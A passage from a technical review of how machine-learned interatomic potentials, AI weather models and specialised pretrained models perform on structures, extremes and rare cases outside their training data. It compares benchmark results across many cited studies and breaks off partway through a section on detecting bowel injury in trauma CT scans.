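In tests of four large models covering organic molecules, crystals and catalysts, force errors were 2 to 10 times larger for structures more than one standard deviation from the training average, a mild threshold. MACE-OFF, a model for organic molecules trained on 951,000 structures, did worst. On 10,000 new molecules, its errors were about ten times larger for those outside the usual range.

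Softening does not explain all of this. MACE-OFF's errors rose for forces that were weaker or stronger than usual, and for molecules that were smaller or larger than usual. A bias towards low forces would not obviously make a model worse on weak forces. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan believe that the models overfit, meaning that they learn patterns specific to their training structures, and that the predicted energy surface becomes jagged for unfamiliar molecules.

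Radius refinement, the simpler of two corrections tested without new DFT labels, tries ten cutoff distances for each new molecule and keeps the one whose graph has eigenvalues closest to the training average. On the 10,000 new molecules, it lowered MACE-OFF's average force error only from 26.75 to 26.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The other correction, test-time training, uses a cheap approximate method that can label thousands of structures a second. It has three steps:

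1. Before use, train the model's internal representation on cheap labels. Then freeze it and train a separate output layer on DFT labels.
2. For a new molecule, compute cheap labels and adjust the representation until the model reproduces them.
3. Predict the DFT energy and forces from the adjusted representation, leaving the DFT output layer unchanged.

Test-time training reduced the average error of a different model, GemNet-T, on unfamiliar molecules from 22.9 to 19.9. Its error on familiar molecules was 12.9, so the training closed about 30% of the gap. The error fell a lot for a minority of molecules and slightly for most.

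Test-time training did better on a harder test. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan trained a model on three molecules (aspirin, benzene and uracil) and used it to simulate naphthalene and toluene. The simulations were unstable even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. After test-time training, they were stable and reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms. Since the correction added no DFT labels, the model must already have held useful information that ordinary training did not bring out. However, methods that need little compute have errors of their own, and Kreiman and Krishnapriyan did not check whether the corrected models predict barriers well.

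### Whether broader training data remove softening

If softening comes from a lack of data away from energy minima, adding such data should reduce it. OMat24 allows a direct test because most of its structures are distorted or heated. Barroso-Luque and colleagues compared models trained on OMat24 with models trained on MPtrj, checking whether they underpredicted energies, forces and vibrational frequencies. They measured the softening scale for forces on the same 1,000 compounds as Deng and colleagues, and tested vibrational frequencies on about 10,000 compounds.

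Models trained only on OMat24 softened less on all three measures, whatever their design. For one of them, eSEN, the softening of vibrational frequencies disappeared. This is strong evidence that the training data cause softening, because the same design softened with some training data but not with others.

Many users, however, run versions that developers have fine-tuned on relaxation data from MPtrj and a subset of the Alexandria database. Developers do this to match the DFT settings of Matbench Discovery, a leaderboard for predicting which crystals are stable. These versions still predicted energies and forces with far less softening than models trained only on MPtrj. But the fine-tuned eSEN again predicted vibrational frequencies that were too low, and its error was larger than that of an eSEN model never trained on OMat24. Two other designs, GRACE and SevenNet, kept a moderate improvement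 in frequencies after the same fine-tuning. A high leaderboard rank is therefore a poor reason to choose a model for work far from equilibrium.

The force test also favours OMat24 somewhat. Its configurations come from simulations at 1,000 K, and OMat24 itself includes simulations at 1,000 K. Better tests use situations that the dataset leaves out, such as surfaces. In *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Mehdizadeh and Schindler (2025) tested 19 models on 36,718 surfaces, mostly of metallic compounds. They computed the cleavage energy, the energy per unit area needed to split a crystal along a plane:

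E_cleavage = (E_slab − n E_bulk) / 2A

E_slab is the energy of a thin slab with two exposed faces of area A, and n E_bulk is the energy of the same amount of material inside the crystal. The table gives the median percentage error for designs tested with more than one training set.

| Design | Relaxation data only | OMat24 only | OMat24 and relaxation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 14.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
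| GRACE | 13.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| MACE | 24.6 | 6.1 | not tested |
| EquiformerV2 | not tested | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Training on OMat24 cut the error by half or more, although OMat24 contains no surfaces. Mehdizadeh and Schindler suggest that the bonds in its strongly distorted crystals resemble the stretched bonds at a new surface. The effect of the training data is clearest for eSEN and GRACE, because the OMat24 version of MACE also had about twice as many parameters.

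Adding more surface data alone would not have achieved this. A version of EquiformerV2 trained on OC20, a large dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, had a median error of 62.7%. The formula needs both energies, and the model probably got E_bulk wrong because OC20 contains no bulk crystals.

The relaxation data slightly increased eSEN's typical error and slightly reduced EquiformerV2's, but removed most of the extreme failures in both models. The number of surfaces with errors above 100% fell from 140 to 18 for eSEN and from 113 to 24 for EquiformerV2.

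Slight softening remains even in the strongest models. UMA, trained on OMat24, identified the most stable surface for 87.5% of materials, the best result of the 19 models, but it still underestimated cleavage energies by about 4% of their average value. On the few surfaces where it failed badly, its predictions were usually far too low.

Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) write in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that OMat24 resolved the softening problem. That is fair for forces in hot crystals, but too strong for surfaces, or for vibrations after fine-tuning. They also note that the size of OMat24 may matter less than its variety, citing work in which models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or beat models trained on OMat24, which is about 250 times larger.

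### Barriers and defects in current models

Predictions of energy barriers have improved less than predictions for surfaces. Bheemaguli and colleagues tested five potentials, without fine-tuning, on 574 paths that ions take through battery materials. They used the nudged elastic band method, which places a chain of configurations between the starting and final positions, links them with imaginary springs, and relaxes the chain towards the lowest-energy route. The highest-energy point on the chain gives the barrier.

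| Model | Average barrier error (eV) | Share of barriers too low | Correct side of 0.5 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | 0.310 | 52% | 79% |
| Orb-v3 | 0.336 | 42% | 85% |
| CHGNet | 0.343 | 73% | 74% |
| SevenNet | 0.344 | 43% | 83% |
| M3GNet | 0.349 | 78% | 74% |

The two oldest models, M3GNet and CHGNet, still underestimate most barriers. The others show no clear bias, but their average errors are hardly smaller, so a model can evidently be free of a general bias and still get individual barriers badly wrong. Orb-v3 and SevenNet were both trained on OMat24, but neither had a lower average error than MACE-MP-0, which was trained only on MPtrj. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training data.

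MACE-MP-0's lack of bias is surprising, because most of its barriers in Deng and colleagues' test were too low. Bheemaguli and colleagues used a larger version of the model, several kinds of ion and a different way of finding the path, any of which might explain the difference.

A few paths on which every model failed raise the average errors. Without the 17 worst paths, the errors fall to between 0.24 and 0.29 electronvolts. Even an error of 0.24 electronvolts changes a predicted room-temperature rate by a factor of about 10,000. Orb-v3's figures are also less certain because its relaxation of the starting or final structure did not converge for 153 of the 574 paths.

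The models were least accurate on high barriers. For barriers above about 1.3 electronvolts, the best model came within 0.1 electronvolts of DFT on only 21% of paths, while for barriers below 0.25 electronvolts every model did so on more than half. Part of this gap is expected, because the same percentage error is larger in absolute terms on a higher barrier. Even so, the predictions are least reliable for the rarest hops, which are those with the highest barriers.

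For other properties, Chepkasov and colleagues review several recent benchmarks, and the results vary widely with the material:

- **Defects in metals.** Shuang and colleagues tested 26 universal potentials on about 54,000 configurations. On a general tungsten dataset, the best matched or beat potentials built specially for the task. All of them did poorly on small clusters with exposed surfaces, and even the most accurate had large force errors at the boundaries between crystal grains in magnetic metals such as chromium and nickel.
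- **Catalysts.** Kempen and colleagues tested 80 potentials. Recent ones predicted the energy of removing an atom from some oxide surfaces accurately, but many failed completely on magnetic surfaces. Errors also grew when the researchers let the potential relax the structure itself instead of supplying one relaxed with DFT.
- **Stiffness.** Stracke and colleagues tested six potentials on nine metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, and four inorganic compounds. All six underestimated how strongly the materials resist compression and overestimated how much they expand when heated, with average errors of 40% and 76%. Both errors are what softening would produce.
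- **Battery electrolytes.** Du and colleagues compared twelve potentials on 18 solid electrolytes. MatterSim, a Microsoft model, did best overall on formation energy, stiffness and vibrations.

Despite its success, MatterSim had a median error of 17.5% in Mehdizadeh and Schindler's test of surfaces, worse than that of any model trained on OMat24, so models should not be ranked on one property alone. The magnetic failures may come from OMat24's unreliable labels for some magnetic materials, and are probably not examples of softening either.

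In the surface benchmark, Mehdizadeh and Schindler gave each model the same atomic positions as the DFT calculation, so they tested its energies but not its ability to find the right structure. Someone who uses a potential in place of DFT needs both and, given Kempen and colleagues' result on relaxation, should expect larger errors than the benchmark reports. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test on 15 elements in which Tahmasbi and colleagues also found that all six potentials often ranked competing low-energy structures in the wrong order.

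A model can have a low energy error or predict the path well and still get the barrier wrong. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a benchmark, discussed by Creed and colleagues, in which the energy error was 0.008 electronvolts but the average barrier error was 0.74 electronvolts. Bheemaguli and colleagues found that on the highest barriers, the models' predictions were most accurate for atomic positions but least accurate for energies. They suggest that a high barrier has steep sides, so a small error in position causes a large error in energy.

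This makes today's potentials more useful for finding a path than for calculating its energy barrier. In at least 66% of the configurations that Bheemaguli and colleagues checked, the models' atomic positions were a better starting point for a DFT calculation than a straight line between the two end structures. Orb-v3 can also separate likely fast conductors from slow ones, misclassifying about one in seven. Predicting how fast a particular battery charges still requires a barrier calculated with DFT, or with a model fine-tuned on configurations near the top of the barrier.

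## How weather models fail on unprecedented extremes

Unlike chemists, who can run a DFT calculation when they need new data, weather researchers cannot produce a record storm on demand. They therefore test AI weather models either by withholding the strongest storms in the archive from training or by waiting for the weather to break records after the training period ends. AI models have failed seriously in both kinds of test, although they have also forecast some unprecedented events well.

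### Training without strong cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest test of the first kind. The test used FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the state of the atmosphere in six-hour steps, because it needed little enough compute to be trained many times.

They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the sea-level pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. From the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015 they made five training sets:

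| Training set | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | A random 25% of the data that included no such moment |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Moments with such pressures in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Moments with such pressures in the tropical North Atlantic |

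The researchers trained 25 models, five on each of five training sets, starting each from different random parameters. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states one day before the storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa, and from another 51 one day after.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. Nearly all forecasts from models trained on the full or randomly thinned data reached Category 5 pressure, but about a day late. When the training data contained no strong cyclones, every forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

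The pattern held across the 20 storms. When forecasts began before a storm became strong, the models trained without strong cyclones followed its development for about a day. The intensification then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. When forecasts began from an already strong storm, these models weakened it towards intensities in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Removing training data at random did no harm, so a smaller dataset cannot explain the failure.

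The error was not apparent from the forecasts, which showed a plausible moderate hurricane. The hurricane was in about the right place because the models trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as the fully trained models. The two groups were also about equally accurate on global weather and weaker cyclones, so a developer comparing the usual global scores would have had no reason to prefer the models that could forecast a Category 5 storm.

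The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer models because those learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes earlier work that found a similar failure with a much simpler system, the Lorenz system, which is a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of its behaviour, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers left out of the training.

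### Why storms in another ocean helped

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because mid-latitude storms often get that deep. Those storms did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different dynamics of the two kinds of storm. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour, while mid-latitude storms get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. A tropical cyclone's strongest winds blow near its centre, and winds in the tropics strengthen markedly as pressure drops below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes, very low pressure often comes with light winds. FourCastNet takes in 20 atmospheric variables at every point, so its inputs can differ considerably between two storms with the same central pressure.

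Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped the models forecast strong cyclones in another. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted that every Category 5 storm in that basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the fully trained models on 3 of the 13 storms there. The models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also predicted that every Category 5 storm in the Atlantic would intensify.

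Both groups still did worse than the fully trained models. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the strong-cyclone data, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Some of what FourCastNet learns about a cyclone may be specific to where it occurred.

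One might suspect instead that the failing models had not learned the relevant physics. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side combines the centrifugal effect of a wind of speed V with the effect of the Earth's rotation, represented by f. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. Since the successful models were no more physically consistent than the failing ones, constraining a model to satisfy the balance might not improve its forecasts of unseen storms.

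### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues tested models on real record-breaking weather. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and counted any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

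Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many records. The definition also includes harmless events, such as an unusually mild January afternoon. Even with this broad counting, heat records made up less than 0.1% of the temperatures in the 2020 test, so they could hardly affect an average score.

The comparison covered three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all land weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than every AI model at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

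The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Most of this growth came from increasing underestimation, as if forecasts for each location had a soft limit. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it only mildly underestimated large heat and wind records. The AI models also forecast too few records overall and tended to make errors on the same events.

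Comparing models only on cases where a record was broken can distort the results, because a model that forecast record heat every day would look excellent on those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with a version of GraphCast adapted to operational data, using cases in which both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate, though on a much smaller set of cases. It also did better on a test that counted both false alarms and missed records.

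There is a further complication, similar to the likely statistical cause of softening. Because developers train these AI models to minimise average squared error, the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, which falls short whenever the outcome turns out to be extreme. If outcomes y vary around a mean μ with variance σ_y², forecast errors have variance σ_e², and both follow bell curves, the average shortfall is

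(σ_e² / σ_y²)(y − μ)

If a month's temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 degrees and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the forecast would fall short by 0.75 degrees on average when the temperature is 12 degrees above normal, and by 1 degree when it is 16 above. An error that grows in proportion to the extreme is therefore partly what we would expect from a forecast that is good on average, even if the model can extrapolate. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the effect should increase with lead time as forecasts become less certain, but the AI models' disadvantage was largest at short lead times.

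### A different way of scoring the same models

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same four models in the same year. They first converted every single-value forecast into a range of outcomes with probabilities, using a statistical correction fitted separately for each model, variable, place and lead time. The correction's only constraint is that a higher original forecast must lead to a higher range. They then scored the corrected forecasts with

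∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The integral starts at a threshold t, so only the probabilities for extreme values count. But the score avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it includes every day in the test and penalises false alarms.

With this method, the models' ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose, even to record-breaking levels. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, ahead of HRES.

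Zhang and colleagues penalise a model's consistent errors, while Biegert and colleagues remove them before scoring. If a model forecasts 38 °C every time the temperature is about to reach 41 °C, its forecast is wrong but very informative, because a user who knows about the error can correct it. An agency that issues raw model output should give more weight to the first study's result, and one that routinely corrects its forecasts has reason to consider the second's.

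However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 702 forecasts per location that they then scored, so it could draw on the extremes of the test year. In practice, a forecaster would have to fit it to earlier cases, none of which, by definition, exceed the record. Biegert and colleagues also used a grid six times coarser than the one Zhang and colleagues used, and a coarser grid smooths out local peaks.

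Neither study covers AI models designed to forecast a range of outcomes. Messori and colleagues point out that almost all tests on record-breaking events have used models that issue one forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Van Velthoven and colleagues got better results on heat and cold records with newer systems, which suggests that this difference matters a good deal, but the review found hardly any independent, published tests of such systems on records.

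### The 2024 rain in Dubai

The Dubai storm's 60 millimetres of rain were nearly twice the local maximum in the training data, so the AI models that forecast it well seem, at first sight, to have extrapolated. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, the preprint of a paper on regional gray swans by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), examined three models' forecasts of the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres at the right time and place. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40. FuXi predicted the timing and location well, but its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 millimetres.

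ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm accurately, so the case does not show that AI models are better. The 60 millimetres is ERA5's average over a square 100 kilometres wide. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport recorded 144 millimetres in 24 hours and that the highest total in the country was 259.5 millimetres. A forecast can therefore match ERA5 and still understate the rain where the flooding is worst.

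Sun and colleagues consider two explanations for the success. A model might extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or it might apply what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, a process they call translocation. The strong southerly wind and the moist air near Dubai were each within the range of past values, but their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new to the area.

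To test translocation, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They capped rainfall at 15 millimetres per six hours, or 30 per twelve, in every similar storm outside the Dubai area, and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The fine-tuned model's forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just above 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, its global accuracy hardly changed, and its rainfall forecasts for the tropics were largely unaffected.

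This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about storms elsewhere influences its forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The cyclone experiment removed strong storms from the training data, whereas this one kept them but gave them false labels. Those labels taught GraphCast that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain, and a model that can extrapolate might well have learned the same false limit.

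Sun and colleagues also computed how sensitive the forecast rain in Dubai was to conditions elsewhere. GraphCast and AIFS both used information from distant regions, even for a forecast only six hours ahead. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the models learned from distant storms. Translocation could arise more simply because these models apply many of the same parameters everywhere on the globe.

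A weather model can underpredict extreme rainfall even when its training data includes a heavier example. Sun and colleagues picked the five heaviest rainfalls from mid-latitude storms between 2020 and 2023, which reached 90 to 100 millimetres in twelve hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres.

Rarity is one likely cause, and smoothing is another. Suppose 60 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances, and none on the other. A forecast that puts all the rain on one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 60 millimetres in each town, for a total squared error of 60² + 60² = 7,200, so its average squared error is 3,600. A forecast of 30 millimetres for both towns always has a total squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. Training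 a model to minimise squared error therefore favours the smoother forecast, which never predicts the 60-millimetre peak.

One day ahead, when the location of the rain was more certain, FuXi predicted 44 millimetres for Dubai, well above the highest local value in its training data. Smoothing therefore probably limited its five-day forecast more than the lack of a local precedent did.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

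Models that produce an ensemble of separate forecasts can avoid much of this smoothing, because each member can place the rain or wind in a different spot without averaging over the possibilities. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They turned each ensemble's predicted cyclone positions into a map of probability density p̂ and looked up the density at the position y where the cyclone actually was. The score averages this over T forecast times:

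−(1/T) Σₜ log p̂ₜ(yₜ)

A lower score means that the ensemble assigned a higher probability density to the cyclone's true position. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that could be scored, and GenCast did so on 78%. FGN's average score was 12.13 and the physics-based ensemble's was 13.06, so FGN typically put about 2.5 times as much density on the true position. Win rates were lower for the 106 earlier cyclones, from 2021 to 2023, on which a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble 68% of the time and FourCastNet 3 did so 58% of the time.

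The score counts only members in which a tracking program found the cyclone, and 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 were excluded because the program found them in too few members. This is unlikely to explain FGN's lead, since the program found the storm in 79% of FGN's members and only 66% of the physics-based ones. A more important limitation is that the test included any cyclone with winds of at least 64 knots. The training data contain many such storms, so the test covered rare events rather than unprecedented ones.

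The improvement in location forecasts did not extend to intensity. At short and intermediate lead times, FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles' forecasts also varied too little, so the true wind fell outside their range too often.

Yet the storms had a realistic structure. Stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in ECMWF's analyses, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for the analyses. This is a looser test than the wind balance that FourCastNet failed, but it shows that a model's cyclones can be too weak and still have a realistic relationship between wind and pressure.

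After fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses, both models still produced storm intensities close to ERA5's, although the amount of fine detail in their wind and pressure fields was closer to that of the operational analyses.

Chalumeau and colleagues caution that their design does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The models trained only on ERA5 forecast different storms in different years, and the test included no ERA5-only version of FGN. The physics-based ensemble also changed in the meantime; for example, its grid spacing was halved in 2023. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning would require running the same model on the same storms before and after it.

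### When AI forecasts of extremes succeed

These results conflict less than they seem to, because AI models did well when the training data contained a similar event of comparable strength, even on the other side of the world, and much worse when it contained only weaker ones. The models also predicted the location of extremes better than their intensity.

Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are seldom unusual even when the cyclone is. A model can therefore forecast the track of an unprecedented storm from familiar conditions, but the storm's intensity may have no precedent in the training data. This explains why FourCastNet could follow Category 5 storms across the ocean after training on data without strong cyclones. Smoothing and the weak winds in ERA5 can also make intensity forecasts wrong, even for familiar kinds of storms.

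Messori and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of weather. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Three to four days ahead, the operational physics-based models moved the front too slowly. AI models predicted its timing and location better but did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. For the record rain in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total by more.

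The division is less clear for heat. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual locations but worse over the whole region and period. They predicted the sharp cooling after the peak better than HRES.

For an event without a precedent anywhere, developers may need to add examples from a physics-based model to the training data. In the meantime, forecasters can combine pretrained and physics-based models, using each for its strengths. Messori and colleagues describe a Chinese system that takes the large-scale circulation from FuXi and the intensity of rain and cyclones from a physics-based model. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's forecasts into a regional physics-based model. The regional model then gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain eight and a half days ahead, compared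 with three days ahead when it used the usual physics-based input.

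## How pretrained models fare in medicine, satellite imaging and other fields

Reports that pretrained models perform poorly in specialised fields often mix up two comparisons. One is the rare-case gap, where a model does worse on a field's rare cases than on its common ones. The other is the baseline gap, where a pretrained model, even after fine-tuning, does no better than a small model trained only for the task.

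A pretrained model can have a rare-case gap without a baseline gap, or the reverse. It could classify farmland in satellite images better than any small model and still miss most floods. A small model could also match the pretrained model on average because both do well on common cases and badly on rare ones. A rare-case gap is a reason to collect more rare examples, while a baseline gap is a reason to ask whether the pretrained model is worth using at all.

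### Small models trained for one task

The main evidence for a baseline gap comes from Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. They noticed that developers of specialised pretrained models often compared these models only with one another. The researchers therefore built stronger baselines for more than fifty tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting, training each one only on the data for its own task.

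For genomics and satellite images they used convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a DNA sequence or across an image. Their procedure, called DASHA, has three steps:

1. Take a standard network and let a fast search choose, for each layer, how many points a filter combines and how far apart those points are.
2. Let another automatic search choose the training settings.
3. If there are several candidate networks, keep the one that does best on held-out data, and train it on the task.

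For time series they used autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x̂ₜ = c + φ₁xₜ₋₁ + φ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + φₚxₜ₋ₚ

Standard software usually considers at most about five earlier values. Xu, Gupta and colleagues allowed up to 512 and used a statistical criterion to choose how many to include. The largest resulting model has 513 parameters, while the pretrained models have between one million and 385 million.

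| Field | Measure | Small model, standard settings | Small model, tuned | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (18 tasks) | Average score, higher is better | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 (Caduceus-PH) |
| Satellite imaging (9 tasks) | Average score, higher is better | 75.7 | 77.9 | 78.8 (DOFA-Large) |
| Time series (28 tasks) | Average error, lower is better | 0.556 | 0.551 | 0.538 (TTM) |

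The tuned model outperformed the pretrained models in genomics, largely because of its results on histone modifications, which are chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around. In the other two fields, it came close to the best pretrained model and beat most of the rest. In genomics, tuning improved the small model by more than the gap between it and the best pretrained model. The long look-back mattered most in forecasting, where the usual automated method, which has a short look-back, had an error of 0.896.

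These results may slightly understate how well the pretrained satellite models perform. Xu, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves and got consistently lower scores on established benchmarks than the developers had published.

Pretraining should help most when labels are scarce, so the researchers also repeated the comparison with 20% of each task's data. With less data, two pretrained models outperformed the small models in genomics, and one did in each of the other fields. Of the three pretrained genomics models in this test, the weakest on the full data was the strongest on 20% of it. Pretraining may therefore help more on tasks with even fewer labels. The study reports average scores, so it does not establish whether small models handle rare cases as well as pretrained ones.

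### Later results in the same fields

Time-series forecasting has changed the most. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's pretrained model of the same name on 100 forecasting tasks without fine-tuning. The model's average improvement over a naive forecast that repeats the last season's values was 11.8 percentage points greater than that of the best model trained for each task. The comparison included decision-tree methods and neural networks, but not autoregression with a long look-back, the baseline that had done so well before.

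*Chronos-2* (2025), an earlier report on the model, also discloses that the pretraining data partly overlap with the training portions of some datasets in a different benchmark. Even so, the margin is large. A newer model, TimesFM 3.0, ranks ahead of Chronos-2 on most types of series in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026).

In genomics, how much pretraining helps depends on the model's design. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, trained three models with and without pretraining on DNA from 135 species. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and true classes, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On finding promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, pretraining raised the score of DNABERT-2, a transformer, from 54 to 77. U-Net, a small convolutional network, scored between 81 and 82 with or without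 pretraining. A plausible reason is that convolutional networks are built to detect short local patterns, while transformers have to learn to do this from data.

But DNABERT-2 was much better at predicting where certain regulatory proteins bind to human DNA, averaging 70 against 44 for the better convolutional network. Other evidence is also mixed. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites work in which DNA models trained from random parameters sometimes matched or beat pretrained ones. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) found that older models built for one task did well on some tasks but were less consistent than pretrained models.

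In satellite imaging, *TerraMind* (2025) reports that its model is the only pretrained one to beat task-specific U-Nets across the PANGAEA benchmark. The comparison omits two of the benchmark's tasks because the team could not reproduce the published results. Such problems are common in this field. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of 152 papers, found 47 cases in which papers reported scores at least five points apart for what appeared to be the same model and benchmark. By comparison, DASHA and the best pretrained satellite model were only one point apart.

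*geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 models under the same settings. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs were competitive on colour images and high-resolution mapping, but models pretrained on satellite data did better on images that also record light outside the visible range. On flood mapping with such images, the satellite model OlmoEarth scored 88.8, while DINOv3, the best photograph-trained model overall, scored 76.3. On a high-resolution land-cover dataset, DINOv3 scored 52.7 and OlmoEarth 43.4.

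The flood result is encouraging for a rare kind of event, but the test measured how well a model outlines floodwater, not how often it detects a flood among thousands of ordinary scenes. Lehmann and colleagues also did not include a well-tuned small network, so their results help more with choosing a kind of pretraining than with deciding whether to use it. In *SHRUG-FM*, Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues (2026) note that simple baselines often do better, and propose flagging images that look unfamiliar to the model.

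Weak baselines are a problem well beyond these three fields. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5, build baselines to compare with deep-learning methods from 36 papers in leading journals. The baselines could not use pretrained parameters or a graphics processor, and each had to run within 30 minutes. The median baseline achieved 95.5% of the published method's improvement over a trivial prediction, and the baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks.

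The six weakest competitors all worked from raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates, although others did well with the same kinds of input. Many of the published methods were not pretrained, so the comparison is evidence about weak baselines in general rather than about pretraining.

### False alarms in trauma scans

Bowel injury shows how a rare-case gap can arise in medicine. It affects 2 to 5% of patients with blunt abdominal trauma, and a late diagnosis can be fatal. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of detecting it in CT scans. MedCLIP, which matches images to text, received only written descriptions of the injury. RadDINO supplied a numerical summary of each scan to a simple classifier trained on the task. The other three models were a convolutional network, a transformer, and the ensemble that had won a competition on the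 same data. All three learned the task from 3,147 patients, 71 of whom had a bowel injury.

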